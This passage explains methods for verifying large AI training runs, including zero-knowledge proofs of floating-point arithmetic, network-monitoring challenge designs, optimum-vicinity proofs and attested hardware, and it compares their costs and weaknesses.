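A proof can also describe floating-point arithmetic directly. To add two floating-point numbers, the circuit has to compare their exponents, shift one mantissa, add, find the leading digit and round. A GPU has hardware for all of this, but in a finite field each of these operations needs constraints on individual bits.

DeStefano and colleagues estimated that proving a single pass of the trained GPT-2 over two tokens, following the IEEE 754 standard exactly, would need 18.5 billion constraints and, by extrapolation, take 37 hours. Their system, Spain, needed 1.63 million constraints and took 50 seconds. Running the model itself took 79 milliseconds.

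Spain saves most of this work by requiring each equation to hold only approximately. Where an ordinary proof shows that $ab - c = 0$, Spain shows that

$$|ab - c| \le \epsilon$$

so nobody has to describe how the rounding happened. For matrix products it also uses a shortcut that checks a product without recomputing it.

Spain doesn't hide the data or weights, and its tests don't include training. Its auditor took 22 seconds to check the two-token proof, far longer than running the model takes, though checking many passes together spreads the fixed overhead across them. Training would also require a smaller permitted error. The machine-learning tests allowed each operation to be off by up to $2^{-20}$, about ten times the 0.0000001 update that vanished at 16 bits, and a trainer could use errors of that size to steer the run a great deal without being detected.

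Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study a related theoretical problem in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*. In their proofs, both parties compute approximately. The auditor almost always rejects a result further than $\Delta$ from the exact answer, but an honest trainer is guaranteed to pass only if the result is within a much smaller distance, $\Delta_0$. By their bound, the extra bits of accuracy this requires grow roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation. A training run is extremely deep because each step builds on the last, so ordinary BF16 results would probably fall far outside $\Delta_0$. The proof also compares the result with exact arithmetic, while an auditor of a GPU run wants to know whether the trainer got the rounded result that the GPU should have produced.

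### The June 2026 design

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove the actual BF16 computation of a very large pre-training run. They give a design and cost estimates, but nobody has built the whole system. The trainer's GPUs would train almost normally, and the proof would later cover only the pieces that an auditor selects.

The design relies on the committed specification, the hashes the trainer publishes during the run, and devices that monitor the network between the trainer's machines. Without these devices, all the evidence would come from the trainer, who could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place.

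In the strongest version, the auditor owns these devices and installs them on the cables, where they copy and hash the traffic. A weaker version uses network cards with signed software, which is easier to install but requires trusting the cards' manufacturer. When the auditor later asks about a step, the trainer has to reproduce messages whose hashes match those the devices recorded.

A challenge then works like this:

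1. The auditor picks a step, a tensor and some random entries of it.
2. The trainer loads the stored weights, repeats the relevant computation on a GPU, and gives the values to a proof program as private inputs.
3. The program checks that the values match the hashes from training.
4. It recalculates the chosen entries in BF16 and FP32 and produces a proof of the result.

The program never repeats the whole computation inside the proof, which avoids most of the work. The design includes special circuits for common operations so that the remaining arithmetic needs fewer constraints. One multiplication and addition together take about 90 constraints. BF16 has 65,536 possible values, so a table can list the output of any activation function for every input, and each lookup takes about 15 constraints.

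In a product of two 16,384 by 16,384 matrices, each entry takes about 1.5 million constraints to check. Checking the proposed 4,605 random entries still takes 6.8 billion, compared with about $4 \times 10^{14}$ for the whole product. According to DeStefano and colleagues, most people consider more than about 540 million constraints unreasonable on a single machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose proving each layer separately, in parallel, and folding the results into one proof of about 200 KB.

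There are three kinds of proof. The first covers one complete step from the initial weights, on examples the auditor picks, and shows that the committed specification describes a step the trainer can actually run. The second covers sampled steps during or after training. The third enforces limits that the trainer declared at the start. For a limit on computation, each step's proof would update a running total:

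$$F_{\text{total}}(t) = F_{\text{total}}(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}(t) \le F_{\text{max}}$$

A regulator could use this for a rule like the EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. The total includes only the steps in the committed chain.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a $100 million run would cost the trainer $2 million to $10 million more, mostly because of deterministic kernels. They estimate that the proofs would cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget, and they think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months.

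### Where the design could fail

The design needs bit-exact determinism, since an honest trainer could not otherwise reproduce the published hashes. It needs both repeatable kernels and a proof circuit that rounds exactly as the GPU does. The proposed circuit adds products one at a time and rounds each total to the nearest FP32 number. Tests in *Hawkeye* showed that an H100 adds 16 products at once and cuts off extra digits, so a circuit built as described would reject many honestly computed H100 results. The circuit would have to copy each chip's behaviour, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list moving their circuits between chip designs among 13 open problems.

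They consider a proof of backpropagation (the method that computes the gradients) the riskiest of these problems, and write that nobody has demonstrated one for a network with at least a million weights. This conflicts with Kaizen and zkDL, which both report proofs for networks with 10 million weights. The claim may still be true of native floating-point arithmetic, for which the published systems prove only predictions or single operations.

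The network devices observe packets, but the trainer's replay produces tensors, so somebody has to work out exactly how the communication library turns tensors into packets. The devices also can't detect data that GPUs exchange inside a machine.

The first version leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with dense models because they are simpler, but they cite DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as evidence that some of the largest models already have a mixture-of-experts design. Like other sampled checks, the proof can miss small, targeted changes.

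### Proving that the result is right instead of the path

For some models, the trainer can prove that the finished weights are correct without proving how training reached them. Tan and colleagues do this for models whose loss is convex, so that training has a best possible answer. They prove that the trained model is close to this optimum, a property they call optimum vicinity. The size of the statement to be proved does not depend on the number of training steps.

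A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose the loss has a single lowest point $w^*$, where the slope is zero, and the slope rises by at least $\mu$ for every unit of distance from it. At a distance $d$, the slope is then at least $\mu d$. Turning this around gives

$$\lVert w - w^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert}{\mu}$$

If $\mu$ is 0.1 and the gradient at the trained weights has length 0.001, the weights are within 0.01 of the optimum. The trainer would only have to prove one gradient over the whole dataset. The trainer also gains almost nothing by picking a seed, because every seed must lead to nearly the same weights.

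This doesn't carry over to deep networks, whose loss has no single lowest point. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but leaves the network's behavior the same. A layer with 768 units has $768!$ such arrangements, all with the same loss. Many other low points belong to networks that behave differently, even if they are equally accurate. A small gradient doesn't show which of these points the trainer was supposed to reach, or whether somebody steered the run towards it. Developers also usually stop training a large language model while its loss is still falling, so the weights may not be near any optimum.

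### Hardware that reports what it ran

Attested hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signed statement from the chip. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When a program starts, the hardware hashes the program's code, shields its memory from the rest of the machine, and signs a report containing the hash. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.

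This works with ordinary BF16 training and doesn't require determinism, because nobody repeats the arithmetic or compares results. But the report identifies only the code. To connect the report to a dataset and a model, the agreed program has to hash the data it reads, the initial weights and the final weights, and include the hashes in the signed report. In a large run, every chip that handles the training state has to be protected in this way. Otherwise, an unprotected machine could change the gradients as they pass between two protected ones.

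*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates the running-time overhead of attested hardware as low and that of zero-knowledge proofs as moderate to high. These ratings are qualitative, and they don't establish the overhead for a training run on thousands of GPUs. That overhead will depend heavily on how often the chips exchange data, because a protected chip has to encrypt whatever it sends out. A trainer should therefore measure it on the real cluster, with the work divided among the GPUs as in the real run.

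The auditor has to trust the manufacturer to design the chip correctly, protect its keys, and sign only trustworthy firmware. The auditor also has to assume that nobody can extract a key from a chip or interfere with it while it runs. That is a strong assumption in a training audit, because the party under suspicion usually owns the machines and may have had them for years. Anyone who extracted a single key could sign reports for training that never happened.

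Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make such chips, and that a state is unlikely to accept a treaty whose verification depends on a firm in a rival country. They estimate that designing, making and installing chips for verification would take six to ten years. Within a single country, or between a company and its client, both sides may already trust the same manufacturer. If the run is also deterministic, the auditor can replay a few randomly chosen steps on other hardware, so a stolen key alone would no longer be enough to fake the whole run.
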